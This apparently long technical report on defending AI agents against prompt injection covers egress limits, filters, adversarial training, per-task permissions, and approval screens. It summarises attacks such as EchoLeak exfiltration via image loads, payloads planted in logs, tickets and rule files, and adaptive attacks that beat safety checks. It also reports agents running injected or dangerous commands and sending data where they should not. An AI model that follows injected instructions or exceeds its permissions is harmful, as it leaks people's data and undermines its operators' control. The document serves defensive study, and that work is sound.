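"Changing state" means altering something that lasts, such as a record, a file or a setting. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires a person's approval or some other reliable check.

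Meta's rule covers damage that Willison's trifecta leaves out. An agent that reads tickets and can see and delete customer records has all three of Meta's properties, even with every external channel closed. The same agent would be safe from data theft under Willison's test, which doesn't cover deletion.

An agent limited to two properties can still cause some harm. An agent with no private data could read hostile comments on a public forum and then delete other people's posts, unless the company counts the forum as a sensitive system. An agent that can read private data but cannot change or send anything can still give a false answer to the person who asked, as happened with the misleading documents in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

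Applying the rule to each session separately works poorly when one job's output becomes another's input. In the earlier example, a saved summary carries a payload from Monday's job to Friday's. If the company trusts the summaries, each job appears to have only two of the properties. To apply the rule properly, the company has to treat anything derived from a stranger's text as untrustworthy in later sessions too.

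How strict the rule is also depends on what counts as a change of state. A literal reading includes saving a summary, so almost any useful batch job that handles private data and outside text would need supervision. A company could exempt output that goes only to a fixed page and changes no other record. This exemption seems sensible only if the page cannot load remote content and no later agent treats its text as trusted.

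Supervision also takes time. If 2% of the 10,000 nightly tickets led to a proposed change, someone would have to review 200 changes each morning. The reviewer would need to see the actual recipient and content of each one, since a label such as "send update" could hide either. Approval also works only on actions that the software submits for review. In EchoLeak, the browser sent the image requests while displaying an answer, so there was no tool call to review.

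### Destination allowlists and relays

A destination allowlist names the addresses a program may contact and blocks everything else. A company can enforce one for its worker processes at a network gateway, and for browser pages through a content security policy. Because the check is in ordinary code, no wording in a payload can add an address to the list.

An allowlist can restrict which services a system contacts, but not who finally receives the data. Some allowed services fetch other addresses on request, which is how Microsoft's services and Bing became relays. Others host many customers, who may include the attacker. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents moved data through public datasets on the platform, so a rule that allowed all traffic to Hugging Face would have allowed this.

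The longer an allowlist is, the more likely it is to include a service that can relay data to an attacker. Copilot's image allowlist had nearly 30 entries at the time of EchoLeak, and several of them covered every site under a domain. To be sure such a list is safe, someone has to know what each service can do with a request and check again whenever a service gains a feature.

It helps to make allowlist entries narrower than a whole storage provider. A company can let the worker read one folder in the company's own account and refuse all writes and all other accounts. To enforce this, the gateway has to inspect the contents of encrypted requests or make the requests itself on the worker's behalf, which takes more work to set up than a list of domain names.

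For many jobs, the model does not need to choose a destination. The ticket agent could have a tool that sends a summary to the team leader at an address fixed in the program, so that the model supplies only the text. A payload could still corrupt the summary but could not redirect it. Where an agent must write to different people, the system could check each recipient against a provenance label on the data before sending.

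### Blocking remote content

An answer displayed as plain text cannot make a browser load an image. If readers need headings and tables, the program can build the page from a short list of permitted elements that excludes images and active links. This is more dependable than searching the model's text for dangerous links. In EchoLeak, for example, the filter missed some forms of link that the page still turned into working links.

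The program has to apply its safeguard before it displays any part of the answer. SearchLeak succeeded because the safeguard ran only once the answer was complete, and the browser had already displayed the beginning by then. Holding back the text until the safeguard finishes would make the assistant feel slower, but building each piece of the page from permitted elements as it arrives avoids most of that delay.

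The same restriction has to cover files and every program that handles them. A spreadsheet can contain a remote link, and a preview generator or search indexer may open that link without anyone looking at the file. The company can strip such links when the agent saves the file, and deny network access to the programs that process it in case some links are missed.

Blocking external images and clickable links means readers cannot see a product photograph from a supplier's site or click through to a source. A program can safely restore some of this by showing images the company already stores, or by displaying a link's full address as text. A reader might still copy a hostile address into a browser, but a nightly job would no longer send data out by itself.

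### Keeping output in the requester's view

A company can also restrict where the agent writes. If its output goes only to a page that only the requester can open, a payload cannot make it put data in a customer's ticket, a public repository or a shared channel. If the agent also reads with only the requester's access rights, the page will contain only data the requester was already entitled to see.

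Without those access rights, even a private page can show the requester data they should not see. The page must also not load remote content. In EchoLeak, Copilot's answers appeared only to the employee who had asked, but the data still leaked when the browser requested an image.

The requester can still pass the output on. Suppose a payload adds another customer's account details to a draft reply, and the team leader sends it without reading to the end. Putting the draft on a separate page gives them a chance to catch this but does not guarantee that they will.

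Some agents, such as those that answer customers, have to write to outsiders. The company can give the step that writes the reply access to only that customer's records, so that a payload in the customer's message can't make it send anyone else's data. If the reply only needs to confirm receipt or give a ticket's status, fixed templates are safer still, because ordinary code can fill in the ticket number and status without any text from the model.

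## How far model training and filters lower the chance of success

Closing egress channels limits what a payload can do after a model follows it. Developers also try to stop the model from following it, by training models to ignore instructions in data and by running classifiers, usually smaller models, that screen text for signs of an injection. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes both as part of Anthropic's defences.

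### Training against an automated attacker

In adversarial training, the developer puts hostile instructions in the web pages, emails and tool results that a model reads while it works on an ordinary task. The training rewards the model for completing the task and penalises it for following the hostile instructions. Without the reward for completing the task, a model could score perfectly by refusing to read outside text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a version in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red writes the instructions.

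In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If those rates applied to the 100 hostile tickets in the earlier example, and each ticket succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one success would fall from 98% to 19%. These results probably overstate Astra's resistance, because the tests also use GPT-Red and Astra had trained against attacks of that kind.

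Resistance also depends on where the hostile text appears. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test the company reported, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) locates the weakness in text that users paste into their own messages. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* also lists pasted text as an area where the model behaves differently from Opus 5. This may be because training teaches a model to distrust tool results and obey the user, and pasted text arrives in the user's message.

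Document pipelines may have the same weakness. When a query combines an analyst's instruction and a customer's message in one prompt, the customer's words can reach the model as if the analyst had typed them. A low success rate for payloads in tool results is weak evidence that payloads would rarely succeed in such a prompt.

Bulk jobs also tend to use cheap models, which have often been easier to hijack than expensive ones, though that gap may be narrowing. In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (2026) reports a large improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

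### Where classifiers look

An input classifier scores a document or tool result before the model reads it. If the score passes a threshold, the software can remove the text or stop the job. An output classifier checks the model's proposed actions, such as commands, before the software runs them. Some developers also use probes, which look for signs of an injection in the model's internal activity, as Yue and Yao's classifier did for batches of questions.

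These safeguards can matter more than the model's own training. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent with extended reasoning on, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them, VentureBeat reported in June 2026. A company that runs the same model in its own software may not get the same safeguards, so its rate could be closer to the higher figure.

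Classifiers also flag innocent text. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the 100 hostile tickets and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 innocent ones. It flags 95 hostile tickets and 99 innocent ones, and misses five hostile tickets. On a night with only one hostile ticket, the company would get about 100 false alarms and at most one real one. Some of the customers whose tickets are delayed by a false alarm might be reporting a phishing email by quoting it. Raising the threshold would delay fewer of these customers but let more payloads through.

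### LogJack

*LogJack* (Shah, April 2026) tested models and commercial filters on agents that read cloud logs, which are programs' records of events and errors. Error messages often include the input that caused the error, so a stranger can get text into a log without any rights in the cloud account.

Shah stored 42 test items in real Amazon cloud resources. Of these, 32 contained payloads among realistic error messages and 10 were harmless controls. Eight models each read every item five times under each of three sets of instructions. One set allowed the agent to fix problems, one pressed it to do so, and one told it only to report. The test software intercepted every command, so none ran.

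The table gives the results when the agent was free to fix problems. Shah counted a hijack when the agent's first dangerous command matched the payload's command exactly.

| Model | Hijacked | Any dangerous command | Dangerous command on a harmless control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
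| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 attempted dangerous commands about as often on the harmless controls as on the attacks, so injection may explain only part of its 15.6% rate. Sonnet 4.6 never copied an injected command, but it attempted other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the controls, which suggests that the payloads still influenced it. Some controls were reports of resolved incidents that listed the repairs already made, and an agent that repeats those repairs can do damage without an attacker.

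Recognising an attack did not reliably prevent harm. Sonnet 4.6 identified the injection in 71.9% of trials, more than any model except Opus 4.6. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed the suspicious part of an injected command and then tried to carry out the rest.

Telling the agent only to report its findings cut the hijack rate to under 2% for every model except Llama, which still followed 30.0% of the payloads. It also eliminated dangerous commands on the controls. Removing the command tools from an agent that only needs to report would have the same effect, even with Llama, and Shah recommends giving agents only the tools they need.

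Among the input filters, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and an open-source classifier from ProtectAI each detected one of the 32 payloads, and Google's Model Armor detected none. The ProtectAI classifier also flagged one harmless control. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect tool results. But the filters detected the same payloads when Shah removed the surrounding log text, so an attacker could evade them without disguising the payload itself. Checking the agent's proposed commands worked somewhat better, because dangerous commands have recognisable forms. Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that its reward programme didn't cover bypasses of its safety guardrails.

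Several of these models were already old in April 2026. Shah's agents could attempt any command, whereas many real agents cannot. Shah wrote all the payloads by hand and identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval for Sonnet's 0%, with an upper limit of 2.3%. That limit is probably too low, because the calculation assumes 160 independent trials, when the trials were 32 payloads run five times each.

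### Results for newer models

Newer models have done much better than older ones on the same tests. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems against attacks, supplied the attacks for two of the comparisons below. The Anthropic figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and TechFeed describes the 28 scenarios behind them. The remaining comparison comes from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which covers office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio.

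| Test | Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI and Gray Swan | Coding, tool use, computer use | 15 | On for Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Anthropic and Gray Swan | Coding, tool use, computer use | 15 | Unconfirmed | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |
| PromptArmor | Office tasks | 5, presumably | Unconfirmed | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% |

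Each row shows progress on one test. The rows cannot be used to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's, even where both companies used Gray Swan's attacks and allowed 15 attempts, because OpenAI's set contained 1,810 attacks and Anthropic's contained 1,130.

PromptArmor tested 22 models on the same set of tasks, so its results allow a comparison between companies. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 were both at 10.0%. The margins of error are too wide to separate Astra from the Claude models, but Carbon's lead over them is larger than the margins. At the high end, attacks on Grok 4.5 succeeded 91.4% of the time. Newer versions were not always safer, since attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time on Kimi K3.1 Pro and 31.4% on Kimi K3. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding attacks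 that work, and it built the test to include some that succeed against leading models.

The same model can also have very different attack success rates in different settings. Opus 5 had that 10.0% rate in PromptArmor's office tasks, while The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported a similar spread for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

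If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. The actual rate rose much more slowly, which suggests that attacks succeeded early in some scenarios and almost always failed in others. Repeated attempts still more than quadrupled the attacker's success rate. For a job that reads thousands of strangers' tickets every night, a rate measured over many attempts is more useful than a single-attempt rate, ideally from a test with the company's own prompts and model.

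### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests use attacks written in advance, but a real attacker can study a defence and revise the payload until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences which pass fixed tests fail against attackers who adapt to them. Shah cites a similar 2025 result by Zhan and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks got past all eight defences they tested.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. Heaton (2026) recounts in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that a firm commissioned by Anthropic recorded no successful injections in 720 runs, but an independent researcher's targeted attack then succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time on a small sample.

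Both results can be right because the researcher used a different kind of attack from those in the test. If the runs were independent, zero successes in 720 would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence, but only for attacks like the ones tested. More runs of the original scenarios would have made that estimate more precise, but no closer to the rate for the researcher's attack.

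### Whether the remaining risk justifies heavy restrictions

The argument for relying more on models starts with how quickly they have improved. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who wrote that combining Opus 5's training with probes and the automatic check in Claude Code brings the success rate of prompt injection to about zero. In another of OpenAI's tests, agents found a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

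Restrictions have drawbacks even if no attacker ever appears. Agents that see too little can make poor decisions, and approvals take up people's time. Suppose that narrowing an agent's access would cost a company $20,000 a year in lost usefulness and save it $1 million if an injection succeeded. The restriction is worth its cost only if the yearly chance of a successful injection is above 2%. At 0.5%, it would save an average of $5,000 a year, a quarter of its cost.

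David C's December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued instead that training may never rule out injection, so designers should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the consequences. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also acknowledged in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Adaptive attacks strengthen the centre's case because they make the estimate behind the cost calculation less reliable. If an attacker who had studied the company's agent raised the yearly chance from 0.5% to 20%, the same restriction would save an average of $200,000 a year. The company could not have learned of the higher chance from a fixed test.

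Restrictions also protect against mistakes unrelated to injection. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Even when given a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the model sent data where it should not have in 4.5% of the relevant tests. OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. Better resistance to injection would not by itself prevent such errors.

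Some restrictions are worth having on either view. The ticket agent does not need the 40 stored access tokens, so removing them has almost no downside and is worthwhile even if an attack is very unlikely. Limiting the agent to one ticket at a time is a harder choice, because it could then no longer compare tickets. A company with a more resistant model could reasonably allow wider access in that case, provided a successful attack would expose little and the company could undo any changes. The model's resistance is a much weaker reason to leave 200,000 customer records within reach, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

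## Limiting each call to the requester's rights and the task

A company that cannot count on a model to resist every payload can still limit what a hijacked model is able to do. One rule covers most of this. An agent may make a call only if the requester has the right to make it, the company lets the agent use that right, and the current task needs it:

allowed calls = R ∩ A ∩ T

Here R is the set of calls the requester may make, A is the set the company allows the agent to make, and T is the set the task needs. Their intersection (∩) contains only the calls that appear in all three. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a grant gives the agent part of the user's authority for one task, within the limits of the organisation's policy.

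Each set excludes something the others allow. The team leader in the ticket example may be able to delete tickets and email customers, so R alone would let the agent do both, but the company can leave those calls out of A. T then limits the agent to reading the current ticket and the record of the customer who filed it. When the requester is an administrator, as in AppOmni's test of Now Assist, R excludes almost nothing, so the limits have to come from A and T. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents in companies, warns against treating user access and agent access as interchangeable.

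Companies have rarely applied T to their employees, because nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, which a program can use to work out the permissions when it assigns the work. Turning that text into an accurate list of permissions is still hard. The nightly ticket job is an easy case, since the task never changes and an engineer can write the list once. An assistant that receives a new request every few minutes needs a way to generate the list automatically.

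### One permitted call and one refused call

Surapani and colleagues trace a request through such a system. An employee asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a payload with an instruction to send the employee's salary details to an outside address. Before the agent starts, the system grants it permission to read that week's calendar, but not to write or send anything.

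| Stage | Calendar call | Salary call |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | The employee's request | Text in an invitation |
| Requester's rights | Held | Probably held, since the salary is the employee's own |
| Task grant | Covers the call | Does not cover the call |
| Decision | Allowed | Refused before the call runs |
| Log entry | Who asked, which agent acted, the call and the rule that allowed it | The same details, with the reason for refusal |

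The policy enforcement point refuses the salary call because the task doesn't need it, though a check on the requester's rights alone would probably have allowed it. If the agent then proposes an email to the outside address, the policy enforcement point refuses that too, because the grant includes no right to send. Neither refusal depends on recognising the invitation as an attack, so rewording the invitation doesn't help the attacker.

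The log entry leaves out sensitive argument values and includes a fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so later tampering can be detected. The employee can then review the refusal and approve the call once if it was legitimate.

### Why the check sits outside the model

Text that gets a model to propose a call could also get it to approve the call. Even without an attacker, models are not fully reliable at deciding whether a call should go ahead. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested whether agents wait for the proper conditions before opening restricted records. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on 86.1% of these tasks without a checklist, while every model tested succeeded on at least 97.2% with one. But the checklist is still an instruction to the model, and a payload can contradict it.

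The best place for the policy enforcement point depends on the information it needs. According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the model has access to the task but is useless if some calls take another route. A check at the email service catches every message sent through it. But it may have only a valid token and an outside recipient to go on, so it must either refuse all outside email or allow this message along with the rest. They recommend using both, with the check near the agent applying the task's limits and the service refusing anything that bypassed that check.

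Surapani and colleagues estimate that a full policy evaluation may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. If the ticket job makes 20,000 reads and each needs a 100-millisecond evaluation, the evaluations add about 33 minutes when they run one after another. That hardly matters for an overnight job, but someone waiting for a chat assistant would notice a delay on each of 50 calls.

### Carrying the requester's identity to the data

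A database can apply the requester's rights only if the call identifies the requester. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access on a user's behalf, has an extension for this called Token Exchange (RFC 8693). The team leader signs in, and the agent's software receives a token. When the agent needs the ticket database, the software exchanges this token at the company's authorization server for one meant for the database. The new token can identify both the team leader, whose rights apply, and the agent acting for them. The standard also permits a token that identifies only the team leader, but then nobody can tell from the database's log that an agent made the call.

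Token exchange conveys the requester's rights much better than it conveys the task. Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary OAuth permission, such as the right to read files, does not specify which files the task needs, who may receive them or when the task ends. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can carry these details, but services have no shared vocabulary for describing tasks.

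The requester's identity can also be lost between the request and the agent's calls. Amazon Bedrock Agents, a platform for building agents, checks every call against the permissions of the agent's service role, but the call does not identify the person the agent is working for. When one Bedrock agent calls another, it uses the role's permissions rather than a narrower set derived from the user's request. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that an agent handing over part of a task pass on only the rights needed for that part. Few companies seem close to this. In a 2026 industry survey cited by Surapani and colleagues, only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in every environment.

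Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use one, but a token can stay valid after its task has ended. Suppose a user authorises an hour of database queries and cancels after 45 minutes. If the database checks only the expiry time, the agent can keep querying for another 15 minutes. Zhou and Zhang add that a sub-agent may continue after the main agent has changed its plan, and that a cached result can remain available after the right to read its source has ended. Cancelling a task therefore has to revoke the token, stop queued calls and sub-agents, and clear cached data.

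The token should also stay out of the model's context, because a payload can make the model repeat anything there. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials and makes approved requests for the agent. A hijacked model can still misuse a permitted call, but it can't leak the token.

### Applying the rights inside the database

Once the requester's identity reaches the database, row-level security can limit each query to the rows that person may see. Trusted code has to set the identity and prevent queries from changing it, or a hijacked model could write a query that switches to another person's identity and accesses their rows. If the software reuses one database connection for several people, it also has to clear the previous person's identity before handling the next person's request.

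Snowflake's restricted caller's rights apply two of the three sets in the database itself. A procedure or service runs with the caller's rights, but it can use only those that an administrator has separately allowed its owner to use on callers' behalf. Snowflake's *Privileges and model access for Cortex AI Functions* gives the example of a chatbot service that calls a language model. The call fails unless the user's role has the privilege to call AI functions and the role that owns the service has the "caller" version of that privilege.

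Snowflake's default settings weaken this arrangement for AI functions. The AI privilege is granted to the PUBLIC role, which every user has, so the check on the caller excludes nobody until an administrator revokes that grant. Administrators can instead grant access to individual functions, but revoking one of those grants has no effect on a role that still has the general privilege. The privilege also doesn't apply to queries inside Snowflake native applications. Restricted caller's rights don't take the task into account, so a service that may read customer records for one purpose can read them for another.

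### Filtering search results before the model reads them

A document search should apply the requester's permissions before any text reaches the model. *CAGE-1* says that applying policy only after the agent has generated a response is too late. By then, a payload may already have made the agent send restricted text elsewhere through a tool call. A filter on the finished answer would also have to recognise restricted facts that the model had reworded.

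The order of filtering and ranking also affects answer quality. Suppose a search ranks a whole collection, takes the best ten passages and removes those the requester is not allowed to read. If the requester can read 5% of the collection, and relevant passages are as likely as any others to fall within that 5%, an average of half a passage remains. Filtering first lets the search return the best ten passages the requester can read, provided there are that many.

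This method depends on accurate permissions in the index, but those permissions can be out of date, as in the Microsoft and Salesforce products described earlier. It also doesn't protect restricted facts that someone has copied into a more widely shared document.

### Jobs that run with nobody signed in

The nightly ticket job runs at 2 a.m., when no team leader is available to sign in. The company could store a long-lived token from the team leader so that the database could apply that person's current rights. But the token would work at any hour for months, and anyone who stole it could use it for other purposes.

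A service identity with narrow permissions avoids storing a personal token, but its permissions can gradually stop matching the requester's. If the team leader moves to another department, the job may keep sending them summaries of tickets they can no longer open. Zhou and Zhang note more generally that delayed operations can outlive their approvals.

It seems better to save a signed grant that names the team leader, the task and an end date. Each night, a trusted program looks up the team leader's current rights, removes any outside the grant and obtains a token that works only for that run. If the team leader has lost access to some tickets, the job skips those tickets. The weak point is the trusted program, because an error there could give the job the wrong person's rights, and the database could not detect it.

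A summary for several readers should also be limited to records that all of them can open. If two team leaders can each open 500 tickets but have only 100 in common, their shared summary should draw only on those 100. Otherwise, each leader may learn about tickets that only the other can open. Separate summaries can cover all 500 tickets for each leader but require more model calls.

### Progent's rules for tool calls

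For tasks that vary, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write T from the user's request. T is a list of rules, each naming a tool and the arguments it may receive. Ordinary code checks every call against the list and blocks any that no rule allows.

In one example of how Progent works, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so Progent proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, Progent restricts Slack messages to that account. One of the recent emails contains a payload instructing the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the call fails, and the agent goes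 on to post the summary.

A payload could also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver to check whether each proposed change would allow any call that the old rules blocked. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while those that add permissions (6% in the team's tests) need approval. The initial rules are harder for an outsider to influence, because Progent writes them from the user's request before the agent reads any documents.

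The team tested Progent on two benchmarks, ASB and AgentDojo. In AgentDojo, agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading hostile content. With GPT-4o as the agent, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

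For the main results, the team simulated a careless user by automatically approving every added permission. The solver's guarantee therefore did not apply, and the 1.0% rate measures how well the model wrote and updated the rules. When people reviewed the initial rules and every added permission, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. On ASB, most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

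Progent limits actions more than reading. For AgentDojo, the team allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task so that agents could gather information for planning. This would be unsafe in a document pipeline whose read-only tools could reach 200,000 customer records. Progent also cannot stop a payload that changes only the agent's written answer, and a vague request can produce rules that are too broad.

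### Where the rule is weaker than the policy

Ordinary code enforces a rule exactly as written, including any mistakes in it. *NOMOS* (2026) converts written policies into checks on tool calls. Without these checks, attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks succeeded 46.5% of the time with one open model and 44.1% with another. With the checks, none of the banking attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful carried out a harmful action. Across all four groups of tasks, one such attack carried out harmful actions with one model and two did with the other, all in the travel tasks.

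In one of those cases, the check was looser than the written policy it was supposed to enforce and let the agent create a calendar event for the attacker. In another, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request, which the written policy did not forbid. The benchmark's own measure also missed some failures, including payments that payloads redirected to people the user had paid before, and nine tests with one model in which the agent deleted things on an attacker's orders. A company that tests its own rules should therefore check what the agent changed as well as whether the attack met a benchmark's definition of success.

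Strict rules can also block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway that allowed payments only to approved recipients. Task success without an attack fell from 100% to 80%, because the gateway blocked one legitimate first payment to a new recipient. In this small test, both models had already resisted every attack without the gateway, so it had no successful attacks to prevent.

### Testing which permissions a task needs

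An administrator can also find unnecessary permissions by removing them and repeating the task. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to rule files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. An attacker who can edit a rule file can add instructions to read credentials or upload data.

Aletheia uses a language model to list the permissions a rule file requests. It then runs a coding task once with all of them and once more for each permission, with only that permission removed, starting each run from the same files. The agent reads the full rule file in every run, but an isolated environment blocks whatever the missing permission would have allowed. If the finished code passes the same tests with and without a permission, Aletheia reports that permission as unnecessary and marks the rule file as suspicious.

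In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the rule file also tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside machine. The upload requires permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the machine. Renaming the function doesn't require that connection, so the upload instruction stands out even if its wording looks harmless.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files in the evaluation and three of 85 benign ones. Checking a benign file took about 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. But every test used the same renaming task and the same model. Renaming a function needs no network connection, so a request for one is easy to identify as unnecessary. An attack would be harder to detect in a task that needs to upload files, particularly if the attacker sent data to the same destination.

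The flag also doesn't prove bad intent, since a permission that one task doesn't need may be useful for another. An administrator can't assume it is safe to remove all the flagged permissions together. If two tools can each do the job, removing either one has no effect, but removing both makes the task impossible. For 12 permissions, Aletheia needs 13 runs, whereas testing every combination would take 4,096.

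A company could test its ticket agent in the same way on a copy of its data. It would need a reliable test of whether the summary was still good, which is harder to write than a test of whether a function works. The company could also miss rare cases, because a permission that the agent needs only for a monthly billing dispute would look unnecessary on most nights.

### What an approver has to see

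When a call is too consequential to run automatically but too useful to forbid, the software can pause it and ask a person for approval. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) say this works only if a hijacked agent cannot produce the approval itself and the approval applies to exactly the action that runs.

The researchers compare the second condition to European rules for online payments, under which the code a customer enters is valid only for the amount and recipient shown on the screen. A person's approval of an agent's call should likewise cover every argument, expire soon and work only once. If the approval covers a whole session or only the tool's name, a payload can change the recipient after the person has agreed. The researchers could test this in eight agent frameworks, and four allowed the action to change after approval.

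Trusted code also has to write the description that the approver reads. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could describe an email accurately but leave out a recipient it had added. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as automatic approvers and found that they caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read one generated from the actual call. With the generated description, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, though mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. The study did not test human approvers.

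An approver can miss what is wrong with an action even when its description is complete. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A payload makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look correct. To spot the problem, the approver needs to know how the agent made the file and what the user allowed.

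The researchers tested four kinds of approval screen on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. Half the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
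| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen showed more information, but even with the best screen they approved almost a quarter of them. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. When the harm depended on several earlier steps, each of these screens led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30. The researchers also tested software that tracked how files were made and blocked calls automatically. It cut one agent's rate of unsafe actions from 43.3% to 5.0%, which suggests that a company should block what it can by rule and keep human approval for the rest.

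### Why frequent requests weaken approval

The better screens take about twice as long to read as the short description, so a busy team leader has an obvious reason to skim them. If the ticket job proposes 200 changes a night, as in the earlier example, reviewing them takes about an hour and 50 minutes with the better screens, at 33.2 seconds each, compared with 54 minutes with the short description, at 16.3 seconds each.

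Users often respond by turning approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in one session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't explain what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure more than growing trust. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as genuine permission.

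A hijacked agent can also exploit a human approver's fatigue by sending many requests. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that limited such floods, but flooding still succeeded 45–60% of the time against a simulated human approver. Blocking an agent after several refusals would help, but a payload could then stop legitimate work by making the agent send requests that will be refused.

Companies can reduce permission requests by allowing routine calls in advance and asking only about actions that are hard to undo. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which examined 21 research systems and five commercial agents, found that the commercial products tend to offer AI-based safeguards as the only alternative to constant requests. These safeguards, often an automatic reviewer, bring back the uncertainty of relying on a model.

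### Answers based on partial information

An agent with narrow rights can give a confident answer without having seen a document that would have changed it. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that advises on buying a company. The documents it is allowed to read support going ahead with caution, but a restricted annex describes an uninsured liability that should stop the purchase. The access control works correctly, yet the person who reads the advice doesn't know that anything is missing.

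Tallam's benchmark has 72 tasks in company acquisitions, compliance audits and security incidents. In 58 of them, the agent cannot see something important. A simple program that answered from the visible documents without mentioning the gap gave a misleadingly complete answer in all 58, while programs that reported the gap never gave one. In early tests of actual models, GPT-4o gave a misleadingly complete answer in about 5% of the acquisition tasks with missing information, and Claude Opus in none.

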